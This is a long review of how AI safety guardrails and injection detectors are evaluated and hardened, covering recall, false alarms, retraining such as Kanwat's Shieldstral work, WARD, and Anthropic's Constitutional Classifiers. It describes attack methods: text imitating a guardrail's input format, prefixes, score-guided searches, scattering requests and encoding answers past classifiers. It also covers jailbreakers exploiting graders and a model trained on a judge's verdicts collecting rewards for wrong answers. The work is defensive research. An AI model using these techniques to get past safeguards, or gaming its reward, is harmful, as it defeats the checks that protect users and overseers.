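A guardrail can have high recall under attack because it flags the attack text, whatever request comes with it. Evaluators can test for this by attaching the same text to harmless requests and counting the flags. The gap between the flag rates for harmful and harmless requests indicates how much the verdict depends on the request. Inside jailbreak templates, the gap was 11 percentage points for MD-Judge and 82 for Llama Guard 3 8B.

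A false positive rate measured on ordinary text does not show how often a guardrail flags harmless text that looks like an attack. Kanwat put a simple pattern detector in front of Shieldstral to flag any text containing labels like those in a guardrail's input format. The detector stopped every attack in one group of tests and about 77% in another, and the false positive rate on ordinary harmless text stayed at 5.9%. When the attack text was attached to harmless items, however, the combination flagged 87.5% of them, compared with 0.2% for Shieldstral alone. It also flagged 58.6% of harmless texts with label-like layouts that honest users do send, such as forms, chat logs and lists of questions and answers.

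The control can also reveal an improvement that doesn't show up in recall. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a harm detector that flagged 78% of harmless but edgy prompts when they were wrapped in a jailbreak template. After its developers added wrapped harmless prompts to the training data, that rate fell to zero. The detector caught every wrapped harmful prompt before and after the change, so a test with only attacks would have shown no difference.

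*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds two controls for encoded requests. The first places ordinary, unencoded text inside the wrapper that announces an encoding, to separate a guardrail's reaction to the announcement from its reaction to the content. The second runs each guardrail on bare, unencoded harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard differed by 22 percentage points in how often they blocked these prompts, and an evaluator who skipped this step could have attributed the difference to the attack. The harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones, so a guardrail could not tell them apart by subject.

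The flag rate from this control does not belong in the cost calculation, unless honest users really do send such text.

### Fewer false alarms at the price of detection

*CourtGuard*, an injection detector that Wu and Maslowski presented in October 2025 (a 2026 guardrail has the same name), has one copy of a language model argue that a prompt is an injection, another argue that it is harmless, and a third give the verdict. Wu and Maslowski compared this with a single model acting as judge, using three small models and a public benchmark of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The last column is calculated from their results, assuming one attack in every thousand requests. CourtGuard is the better choice if a missed attack does less harm than the number of false alarms shown there.

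| Model | Jailbreaks caught: single judge | CourtGuard | Harmless prompts flagged: single judge | CourtGuard | Break-even cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 195 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 11.8% | 58 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | 32.2% | 5.4% | 3.2% | 138 |

If one missed attack counts as much as 99 false alarms, the debate improves results for Gemma and Phi but worsens them for Llama. All six versions would do worse than having no detector, although the harmless prompts in the benchmark may be harder to classify than ordinary traffic. The break-even values are rough because the paper's tables disagree on some recall figures. One table lists CourtGuard's recall with Gemma as 83.1%.

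CourtGuard also had a lower false positive rate on the harmless NotInject sentences, by 6.4 percentage points on average. But its average precision on the jailbreak benchmark was almost unchanged, because it caught fewer attacks as well as raising fewer false alarms. These results don't show whether debate makes a model better at recognising attacks or only less likely to flag anything. To tell, Wu and Maslowski would have had to compare the two designs at the same false positive rate, which is difficult when a detector returns a verdict without a score.

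Some practitioners set separate limits on missed attacks and false alarms instead of weighing one against the other. In SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the description of a conference talk, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju gives a release rule for a guardrail that his team keeps attacking and retraining. A new version ships only if recall does not fall and false positives stay within a set limit. Under this rule, a team using the single judge could not replace it with CourtGuard on any of the three models, because recall on jailbreaks fell on all of them.

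The rule protects against a gradual, unintended loss of detection. It also blocks some worthwhile changes, such as giving up one point of recall to remove half of the false alarms. It leaves open the size of the budget and which attacks the recall figure covers.

### What would settle the dispute

Those who favour recall and those who favour precision could settle most of their disagreement with two kinds of data that companies rarely publish. The first is an estimate of what each error costs. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, gives a rare example. Sending 5% of legitimate decisions to a human planner added $1.33 to the average cost of a decision, or about $27 for each one sent. At that price, a company that considers one missed attack as bad as 99 false alarms is valuing the miss at about $2,600. The figure would not apply to a public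 chatbot, where a false alarm annoys a user instead of taking up a planner's time, but an operator of a similar system could check and dispute it.

The second is the rate of each kind of attack in real traffic, together with the scores a guardrail gives to the harmless requests around them. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the best setting depends on costs and base rates only through a single ratio: the number of harmful requests times the cost of a miss, divided by the number of harmless requests times the cost of a false alarm. A tenfold error in the assumed rate of attacks therefore shifts the setting as much as a tenfold error in the assumed cost of a miss.

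With both kinds of data, the two camps could put the same numbers into the same formula, and a bank and a homework helper could reasonably choose different thresholds. Critics of fixed attack sets would still object to the formula's recall figure, because an attacker who adapts can lower recall after the company has set its threshold.

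## Whether training can make a guardrail resist injection

When moving the threshold cannot stop an attack, the developer has to change the guardrail itself, usually by retraining it. Training would address concerns about both recall and precision if it raised recall under attack without causing more false alarms. Critics of fixed attack sets would still want to know whether the gain holds against an attacker who adapts to the training.

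Kanwat tested both points on Shieldstral in October 2026. In the attack Kanwat set out to stop, the attacker follows a harmful request with text that imitates the guardrail's input format, and the guardrail then judges a harmless passage the attacker supplied. To defend against this, Kanwat marked where the untrusted text begins and ends, and trained the guardrail to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part.

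### Boundary tokens

The imitation is possible because Shieldstral's labels are ordinary characters that anyone can type. Kanwat's boundary consists of two tokens that nobody can type. For each check, the software does the following:

1. It builds the guardrail's usual prompt with the slot for the untrusted text left empty.
2. It converts the untrusted text into tokens separately, with a setting that turns any control token in the text into ordinary characters.
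3. It puts one reserved token before the result and another after it, and inserts the whole sequence into the slot.

The two reserved tokens are in the model's vocabulary, but its original training never used them and typed text cannot produce them. The method does not delete any text, so an imitated label still reaches the guardrail, but it stays inside the boundary.

Developers have to choose the reserved tokens carefully, because a boundary made from tokens that typed text can produce would be easy to forge. Kanwat found no special token that typed text could still produce on Shieldstral or Llama Guard 3. On Qwen3Guard, typed text could produce 12 of the 26 added tokens, and on ShieldGemma it could produce 242 of 249.

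Without training, the boundary did not reduce the bypass rate, which was 76.8% with it and 75.0% without it. Kanwat had predicted this, because the model had never learned what the two tokens meant.

### Training on the most harmful part

Kanwat's training uses two copies of the guardrail. The teacher is the original model and never changes. The student starts out identical and learns to match a target score for each training text:

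target(c) = max( f₀(c), f₀(s₁), f₀(s₂), … )

Here c is the whole text, s₁, s₂ and so on are its parts, and f₀ is the score the teacher gives a text when reading it alone. In an attacked example, the parts are the original request and the attacker's passage. An ordinary example has no separate parts, so its target is the teacher's score for the whole text.

If the teacher scores a harmful request at 0.99, the attacker's harmless passage at 0.01, and the two together with the imitation at 0.02, the target is 0.99, so the student learns that the attack should not change the score. If the request is harmless and the attacker's passage scores 0.97, the target is 0.97. The formula therefore works without anyone specifying which part is the attack.

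The first term, f₀(c), covers text that is harmful only as a whole. If two parts score 0.1 each but the complete text scores 0.8, the target is 0.8. This works only for combinations the teacher already scores as harmful, and Kanwat did not test attacks that split a harmful request in this way.

The target also limits what the student can learn. If the teacher gives a harmful request a score of 0.2, the student learns to give it 0.2. The training therefore protects the guardrail's existing detection of harmful requests but doesn't improve it.

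Kanwat used 5,000 harmful and harmless items, each in plain form and in two altered forms, which were mostly attacks. Another 1,250 harmless texts had label-like layouts, such as forms and chat logs, to keep the student from learning to flag a layout. Kanwat generated the attacks and so knew where the parts were. The finished guardrail doesn't need to find them and still reads the text once. One training run took about 17 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

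### Results on attacks held out of training

The main test used attack structures, harmless passages and imitated questions that were all absent from the training data. Kanwat ran the training twice without boundary tokens and once with them. The ranges below come from the two runs without boundary tokens.

| Version of Shieldstral | Bypass rate | Clean recall | False positive rate | Harmless items flagged with attack text attached |
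|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Boundary tokens only | 76.8% | 47.8% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| Pattern detector in front | 23.2% | 47.9% | 5.9% | 87.5% |
| Text split and scored in parts | 23.4% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 13.0% |
| Training only | 0.8–1.6% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 0.7% |
| Training and boundary tokens | 0.9% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 0.8% |

After training, these attacks almost never succeeded. Multiplying clean recall by one minus the bypass rate, as before, gives an estimated recall under attack of about 12% for the original guardrail and 46% for the trained one. The false positive rate on ordinary text did not rise, even though it usually does when recall improves.

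The size of any loss on ordinary text is less certain. Kanwat had planned to show that recall fell by no more than two points with training and boundary tokens. The measured change was −0.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −5.0 to +4.8, so the test was inconclusive. Kanwat also added the main held-out measure after seeing a first round of test results, although the bypass rate was far below the 10% goal set in advance.

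Training preserved the original guardrail's strengths but did not fix its faults. The trained guardrail still missed more than half of the harmful items, and it flagged 52% to 54% of the harmless prompts chosen to provoke false alarms, compared with 51.5% before training.

### Alternatives to this training

Simpler changes to the text did little. In an earlier test, Kanwat altered the attacker's labels, removed them, or fenced off the untrusted text with a marker, and between 88% and 93% of flagged requests still got through. Kanwat had expected the altered labels to fix the problem.

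The pattern detector missed 23.2% of the attacks, all of which used labels that were not on its fixed list. Adding those labels would catch these attacks too, so the figure mostly depends on how well the developer guessed which labels attackers would use.

Another alternative applies the same formula without training. Software splits the text wherever it finds a listed label, the original guardrail scores each part, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole text. This method flagged 9.8% of harmless texts with label-like layouts, compared with 58.6% for the pattern detector. But its list of labels had the same gaps, and the guardrail has to run again for each part.

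The strongest alternative is ordinary adversarial training, in which the guardrail learns from attacked examples labelled only as harmful or harmless. Kanwat tested this in an earlier round, using the same harmless passages in training and testing.

| | Training on the most harmful part | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate, held-out attack structures | 1.2–2.0% | 0.9–1.1% |
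| Clean recall | 46.4–46.7% | 83.3–84.6% |
| False positive rate | 5.2–5.3% | 12.6–14.9% |
| AUROC | 0.802–0.803 | 0.921–0.925 |
| Harmful text after the imitation, flagged | 100% | 8.0–8.6% |

At the default threshold, the ordinarily trained version caught far more harmful items but also produced more than twice as many false positives, so these results don't show which method better distinguishes harmful from harmless text. A fair comparison would require raising the ordinarily trained version's threshold until it also caught about 47% of harmful items, then comparing false positive rates. Kanwat's result files don't contain the individual scores needed for this.

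The higher AUROC suggests that ordinary training might do better in such a comparison, although a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better results at any one threshold. Part of its advantage probably comes from training on correctly labeled items from the same public collections as the test. As the two versions stand, if one request in a thousand is harmful, ordinary training is the better choice when missing a harmful request does more harm than about 230 false alarms.

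Kanwat prefers training on the most harmful part, partly because it preserves the original guardrail's behaviour. A developer whose guardrail misses half of all harmful requests may not want to preserve that. A stronger reason, shown in the last row of the table, is that ordinary training taught the guardrail to ignore whatever followed the imitation, so an attacker could put the harmful text there instead. A variant of Kanwat's method that took its target from the original item alone had the same weakness and flagged only 0.8% of texts with harmful content in that position. Taking the maximum over all the parts removed this weakness.

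### A search against the trained guardrail

Kanwat then attacked the trained guardrail with full knowledge of the defence, using 50 harmful items that it normally flagged. Trying every attack structure in the study's catalogue got 4 of the 50 through. A search that used the guardrail's score to improve its attempts got 47 through. When the guardrail had boundary tokens as well as training, the search got 34 through.

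| Version | Recall without an attack | Recall, held-out attacks | Recall, score-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 12% | 0% |
| Training only | 47% | 46% | 3% |
| Training and boundary tokens | 47% | 46% | 15% |

The last two columns are estimates from clean recall and bypass rates, and the search figures come from only 50 items. They still show that most of the gain disappeared once the attacker could adapt. This was also the only test in which the boundary tokens clearly helped, and it compared only one training run of each kind. The 15% may be too high, because Kanwat did not run every attack on that version. An optimised-token attack succeeded on all 20 items tried against the version without boundary tokens.

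The attack text came before the request in 34 of the 47 attacks that succeeded against training alone, and in 29 of the 34 that succeeded against training with boundary tokens. Only 162 of the 10,000 altered training examples placed the imitation before the request, and none of the held-out attacks that produced the 0.8–1.6% result did.

Before training, an imitation got 100% of flagged requests past Shieldstral when it came after the request, but only 15% when it was used as an injection prefix. The 15% came from one fixed text. A search that could vary the text found prefixes that worked on most items, so the low figure was a poor guide to how well the guardrail would resist prefixes in general. A developer who trained and tested only with text after the request would have reported that the problem was nearly solved.

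Position may not fully explain the successful attacks, because every one of them also used a harmless passage that resembled a real user's prompt, whereas the training passages came from a small pool of prepared sentences. Kanwat did not test the two changes separately. The obvious next experiment is to train with as many prefixes as suffixes and with more varied passages, then run the search again.

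In 26 of the 47 successes against training alone, the search could also succeed using only harmless prompts, without imitation. Some of the text always came before the request. The training was not meant to stop this, but it did help against an attacker who doesn't search. The first harmless prompt tried on each item, chosen before the search had any scores, got 28% of items past the original guardrail and 6% past the trained one.

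StruQ, one of the defences on which Kanwat modelled the boundary tokens, trains a main model to ignore instructions in the data. Nasr and colleagues also used prefixes to break it, with an automated attacker that learned to write text to place before the data.

Kanwat's attacker could see the guardrail's exact score. Anyone who runs a guardrail with public weights, such as the trained version of Shieldstral that Kanwat released, can also see its exact score.

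### More false alarms on other guardrails

Kanwat repeated the training on two other guardrails, once each.

| Guardrail | Bypass rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | Harmless items flagged with attack text attached, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 82.0%, 2.5% | 16.9%, 15.0% | 2.4%, 22.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.5%, 0.0% | 23.6%, 23.3% | 10.5%, 25.9% |

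Llama Guard 3's drop is about as large as Shieldstral's. Qwen3Guard's drop provides little evidence, because most of the attacks in this test hardly worked on it to begin with.

After training, both guardrails wrongly flagged harmless items with attack text attached much more often. On Shieldstral, that rate had risen only from 0.2% to 0.7%. The training data had included harmless items with attack text, and Kanwat does not know why the rate rose so much more on the other two. The false positive rate did not rise on ordinary text or on forms, chat logs and similar layouts, so few honest users would notice the change unless they pasted in text that closely imitated the guardrail's own format. But the increase does mean that part of the improved recall on these two guardrails could come from recognising the attack text.

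### Disguising harmless examples too

Oblakov and colleagues took a related precaution when they trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro. If only the harmful examples in a training set are misspelled or transliterated, a guardrail can learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm, as the Granite Guardian models seem to have done. To prevent this, they applied eight kinds of disguise to both harmful and harmless examples. Where they could, they also paired each harmful example with a harmless one on the same subject, so that the guardrail could not classify them by topic alone. A test set built on the same principle pairs fascism with the history of fascism, and drugs with pharmacology.

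The results on Russian requests, with and without disguises, are mixed.

| Guardrail | Plain: false positive rate | Plain: miss rate | Disguised: false positive rate | Disguised: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 2% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason 0.6B | 3% | 12% | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |

Among the three small guardrails, HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest disguised requests, and it raised only slightly more false alarms than the small Qwen3Guard. But disguises increased its false positive rate from 1.6% to 13.2%. The rate was 26.2% for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, even though its training had included harmless text disguised that way. The larger Qwen3Guard missed two percentage points more of the disguised requests than HiveTraceGuard-Pro but raised fewer than half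 as many false alarms.

These guardrails differ in many ways besides the disguised examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method. Oblakov and colleagues also built the test set and used it during development, and five of its eight disguises appeared in training. The other three are mild: all lower case, all capitals and informal rewriting. The team did not test adaptive attacks on the released model, so it is unknown how well the method would work against an attacker who invents new disguises.

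### Unit 42's claim

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, makes a much stronger claim for retraining. Its post *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 10 March 2026, describes a tool that finds text for fooling AI judges, which Unit 42 defines to include models that enforce safety policies. The post concludes that retraining a judge on such text can cut the attack's success rate from about 99% to near zero. It gives no test data for this, no false positive rate and no adaptive test, and it advertises the company's security products.

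The supporting research is in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), a paper that shares the tool's name. Li, Wu and Liu tested judges that decide whether an answer to a question, mostly in mathematics, is correct, and they expressly excluded safety filters. The table shows how often the attack made a judge accept a wrong answer. The training used strings found by attacking models related to the judge, and the last column uses strings found on unrelated models.

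| Judge | Training | Strings used in training | Strings from unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Omni-Judge | Plain | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Balanced | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | Plain | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Balanced | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Plain retraining gave Omni-Judge the improvement that Unit 42 describes, but only on the strings used in training. Against strings from unrelated models, the retrained judge did no better than the original. Balanced training, which gave equal weight to nine kinds of string, reduced the failures to 10.0%. For Qwen3-30B, plain retraining was enough.

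Training Omni-Judge on a variety of attack strings protected it better than training it on the most effective ones. When Li and colleagues trained it on ten strings chosen to cover all nine kinds, it accepted 4.0% of wrong answers containing strings it had not seen in training. When they trained it on the ten strings that had worked most widely, it accepted 98.2%, far more than without any such training. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a developer would still be unwise to collect only the attacks that currently work best.

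The attacker also had an easier task in these tests. The string replaced the whole wrong answer, whereas someone attacking a guardrail has to keep the harmful request so the main model can read it. When the researchers kept the wrong answer and added the string after it, the untrained Omni-Judge accepted 58.1% of the answers.

Li and colleagues did run adaptive tests, repeating their search on the hardened judges. The search found no string that worked in 50 tries on Omni-Judge or 807 on Qwen3-30B. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence, because a similar search had found little on that judge even before training. That earlier search produced 526 strings, but 491 of them contained the correct answer, so the judge was right to accept them, and each of the other 35 worked on only one question. Against 3,954 new strings found on two other models, Omni-Judge still failed 12.3% of the time after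 balanced training and 31% after plain retraining.

Another test trained a small model in mathematics using the Qwen3-30B judge's verdicts as its reward, so the model was rewarded for any answer the judge accepted, right or wrong. In five of ten runs with the original judge, the model collected at least 200 rewards for wrong answers. None of the ten runs with the retrained judge did, and the average number of such rewards per run fell from 655 to 42. This is good evidence that the hardening withstood thousands of attempts by a weak learner in mathematics, but it doesn't establish that a guardrail for harmful content would resist a skilled attacker.

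### Training against an attacker who keeps changing

Some tests described as "adaptive" are much weaker than Kanwat's. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a guardrail that compares each prompt with a store of known attacks, among other checks. One of its adaptive tests appends known injection patterns to jailbreak prompts, so it is effectively a fixed set of attacks. In another, a language model repeatedly replaces words with synonyms to make a prompt less like the stored attacks. More prompts escaped the comparison, but the guardrail as a whole caught more of the prompts than before the rewording. The rewording targeted only the comparison, so an attacker who targeted the final verdict might do better.

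Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, went further and made the adaptive attacker part of the training. WARD is an injection detector for web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on websites, and it reads both a page's code and a screenshot. Its training has three stages:

1. It learns from about 177,000 harmless and malicious pages. The harmless ones include inserted text of the same form as the attacks, such as pop-ups and comments, but with no hostile aim.
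2. It learns from 10,500 malicious pages that also contain text aimed at the guardrail itself, along with 10,500 harmless pages.
3. Another model writes new attacks, remembers which ones worked, and revises those that failed. A checker discards unrealistic attempts, and the successful ones become training data for the next round.

Cao and colleagues added false verdicts, written in the guardrail's own output format, to malicious pages from five test sets. Versions trained without the second stage caught between 17% and 100% of the pages, depending on the test set and where the verdict was placed. The full versions always caught all of them. On one set, the full versions had caught slightly fewer pages without the added text (99.6% and 99.7%), so the text itself may have prompted some flags. That is acceptable in an injection detector, because people who write honest web pages have no reason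 to address a guardrail.

WARD rarely raised false alarms. Its two versions flagged 0.25% and 0.26% of the 7,605 steps a web agent took on ordinary tasks. The smaller version of an earlier detector for web agents flagged 7.2%, and the larger version flagged 13.1%.

For the adaptive test, Cao and colleagues ran the attacking model from the third stage on websites that had not appeared in training. Almost no attacks succeeded within five attempts, the limit used in training, but 3% to 6% of the malicious tasks got past the guardrail within ten. The researchers also tested an adaptive attack from another research group on tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. It succeeded on about 3% of samples when WARD was the guardrail and 92% when Meta's Prompt Guard was. All of those samples were attacks, and WARD's low false positive rate was measured on web pages, so neither figure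 shows how often WARD would block harmless documents.

This is the best result for training among these studies, because the gain held up against attacks that adapted to the guardrail and the guardrail caused few false alarms on web pages. But ten attempts are very few. If every further ten attempts succeeded on 5.6% of the remaining tasks, 100 attempts would succeed on about 44%, though later attempts might do better or worse. Kanwat's trained guardrail also withstood nearly every attack until a search could use its score, and Cao and colleagues' main adaptive test used the same kind of attacker used to train WARD.

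## Whether to test the guardrail alone or the whole system

Kanwat's tests counted an attack as successful when the guardrail let the request through. But such a request does no harm if the main model refuses or misunderstands it, or if an output guardrail blocks the answer. Some evaluators therefore test the whole system and count only the harmful answers that reach the user.

### The case for testing the guardrail alone

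Testing an input guardrail takes a set of labelled requests and one guardrail verdict on each. A whole-system test also needs an answer from the main model and a judgement of that answer, for every combination of model, attack and defence. Hong and colleagues started with 100 harmful requests and produced 166,200 outputs from 11 models, and three automated judges scored each output. If the attack texts were the same for every model, an input guardrail would have to classify only 2,100 texts (each request in its plain form and under each of the 20 attacks).

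Guardrail tests are also easier to repeat. A downloaded guardrail stays the same, but a company can change a hosted model at any time, so Hong and colleagues treat their results on hosted models as measurements from a particular date.

Testing the guardrail alone also shows which layer failed. A system may give no harmful answers because its guardrail caught the attacks or because its main model couldn't carry them out. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the requests when Hong and colleagues asked them plainly, but to only 24.8% on average after one of sixteen attacks altered them. Across five small open models, the attacks turned a harmful answer into a harmless one for 20.3% of requests, compared with 4.2% for six hosted models. In some cases, the small model could not decipher the altered request. A guardrail that missed these attacks could look adequate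 in front of Ministral-8B but fail when the developer switched to a more capable model.

### The case for testing the whole system

The same results also support the opposite view, because an attack does no harm today if the main model cannot carry it out. Bassani and Sanchez give this caution about their own guardrail tests.

Even when the main model answers, the attack may have made the answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this with two attacks that had got past Anthropic's guardrails. They applied the attacks to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

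*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a well-resourced attacker can evade deployed safeguards while the model keeps nearly all of its ability, so an evaluator can't assume that every attack makes the model less capable.

A whole-system test can also find faults in the software between the models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one participant appeared to have found an attack that worked on every question. The output guardrail had flagged the answers, but the software still delivered up to 128 tokens after the flag. A test of the guardrail alone would have recorded a correct verdict and missed this fault.

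A defence can also damage harmless use in ways that a false positive rate doesn't measure. Hong and colleagues tested a defence that reconstructs the user's request before the model answers it. On six hosted models, it cut harmful answers from 26.5% to 4.6%, but accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell by 78.5 percentage points. Refusals rose by only 5.3 points, so most of the loss came from wrong answers to questions the system had accepted.

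### Why separate miss rates can mislead

For a system with an input guardrail, a main model and an output guardrail, the chance that an attacked request causes harm is:

P(harm) = P(passes input) × P(model complies | passed input) × P(passes output | passed input and model complied)

The vertical bar means "given that". This formula is always correct, but evaluators who test the layers separately measure the model's compliance rate on all attacked requests and the output guardrail's miss rate on all harmful answers, instead of the last two terms. These rates can replace those terms only if the layers fail independently.

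Suppose each of two guardrails misses 10% of what it should catch and the model complies with 20% of attacked requests. If the layers fail independently, the chance of harm is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

If some attack texts hide the request from the input guardrail and also make the model disguise its answer, the requests that get past the input guardrail are the same ones whose answers get past the output guardrail.

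| Per 10,000 attacked requests | Independent layers | Same text defeats both guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the input guardrail | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model complies | 200 | 200 |
| Pass the output guardrail | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of harm | 0.2% | 2% |

Separate tests would give identical results for the two systems. In both, the model would comply with 2,000 of the 10,000 requests if there were no input guardrail, and the output guardrail would miss 200 of the 2,000 answers. In the first system, only 20 of those 200 answers come from requests that the input guardrail also misses, compared with all 200 in the second.

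Multiplying can also overstate the danger. If every text that got a request past the input guardrail also made that request unintelligible, the model would comply with none of the 1,000 requests that passed, and the chance of harm would be zero. The separate rates in this example are compatible with any chance of harm from 0% to 2%.

Cunningham and colleagues found real attacks like those in the last column of the table. Attackers got a request past the input guardrail by scattering it through harmless text. They also had the model write its answer in a form that the output guardrail could not interpret without seeing the request. The two guardrails shared a weakness because neither read the request and the answer together.

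An evaluator can run every attack through all the layers, without stopping at the first block, and record each verdict. The same attempts then give each guardrail's recall and the whole system's failure rate, without multiplying the layers' miss rates. A fixed set of attacks may still understate how often all the layers miss the same attack, because an attacker who adapts will look for texts that defeat every layer at once.

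### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the 2025 version, one classifier checks the request and another scores the answer as the main model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

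Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by having people look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Such a strategy matters more than an isolated success because someone without expertise would need help with many steps to build a weapon.

They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on ten forbidden questions. Participants knew how the system was built and received feedback on which answers had succeeded. An answer counted if it contained at least half of the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

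None of the attackers' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the result does not show that a usable system could resist the same attackers.

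The study also measured the effect of each layer on a sample of the participants' prompts.

| Layers in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Each row adds a layer to the ones before it, so the ratios between rows account for overlapping failures. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that the trained model would have answered, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. About 84% of the prompts failed even against the model without safety training, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. A test of the guardrails alone could have counted many of those prompts as dangerous misses.

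Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons. Automated attacks using techniques absent from its training succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The 86% is higher than the 14% in the table because the researchers had discarded attacks that failed against an unrestricted model. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

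Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance, since an increase of 0.38 percentage points would still mean about 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. The increase also depends on how much the constitution covers. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic.

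A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test of the system. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one of its eight levels, and they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. All four finished on the sixth and seventh days, so a five-day test would have ended before anyone passed every level.

### The successor system

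Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This took more compute, so they later put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it to select conversations for a full check. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal values while the main model writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

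In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to separate checks | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
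| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is beyond doubt, but the evidence that robustness improved is weaker. At the rate for separate checks, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. The tests also used different main models, and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. The system in the third row had also passed its bounty test, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it with considerable effort and automated tools.

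Cunningham and colleagues describe their final refusal rate of 0.05% as a large improvement on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, which means much of the improvement does not come from the new design. The 0.05% includes any real attacks that were refused, so the share of harmless requests refused can hardly be higher.

An average false-alarm rate over all traffic doesn't show which kinds of request are wrongly flagged. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, after Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, asking it what protein is led the safety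 filters to move the conversation to a less capable model. The question soon worked normally, and one example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Judging the answers

A whole-system test needs a judge to decide which answers are harmful. The judge is usually another language model, because there are too many answers for people to read, and it can also be fooled. The best reports in Sharma and colleagues' test mostly exploited the grading, by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to match many items on the marking scheme. In the public demonstration, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions.

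Hong and colleagues showed how much a verdict can depend on the judge's input. They took saved answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, under one attack, in which an assistant model helps write the attack prompt. They had the HarmBench judge score each answer twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the full attack prompt. They gave another judge only the answer.

| Assistant model used in the attack | Judged harmful, with attack prompt | Judged harmful, with original request | Judged harmful, answer only |
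|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

HarmBench produced very different verdicts on the same answers depending on whether it was given the attack prompt or the original request. It may have counted harm in the attack prompt as well as in the answer, and it may have missed harmful answers to the altered request when it was given the original. The gap may be smaller for attacks that change the request less. Hong and colleagues rely mainly on the judge that is given only the answer, but they have not yet checked any of the judges against human labels, so the true rate of harmful answers is unknown.

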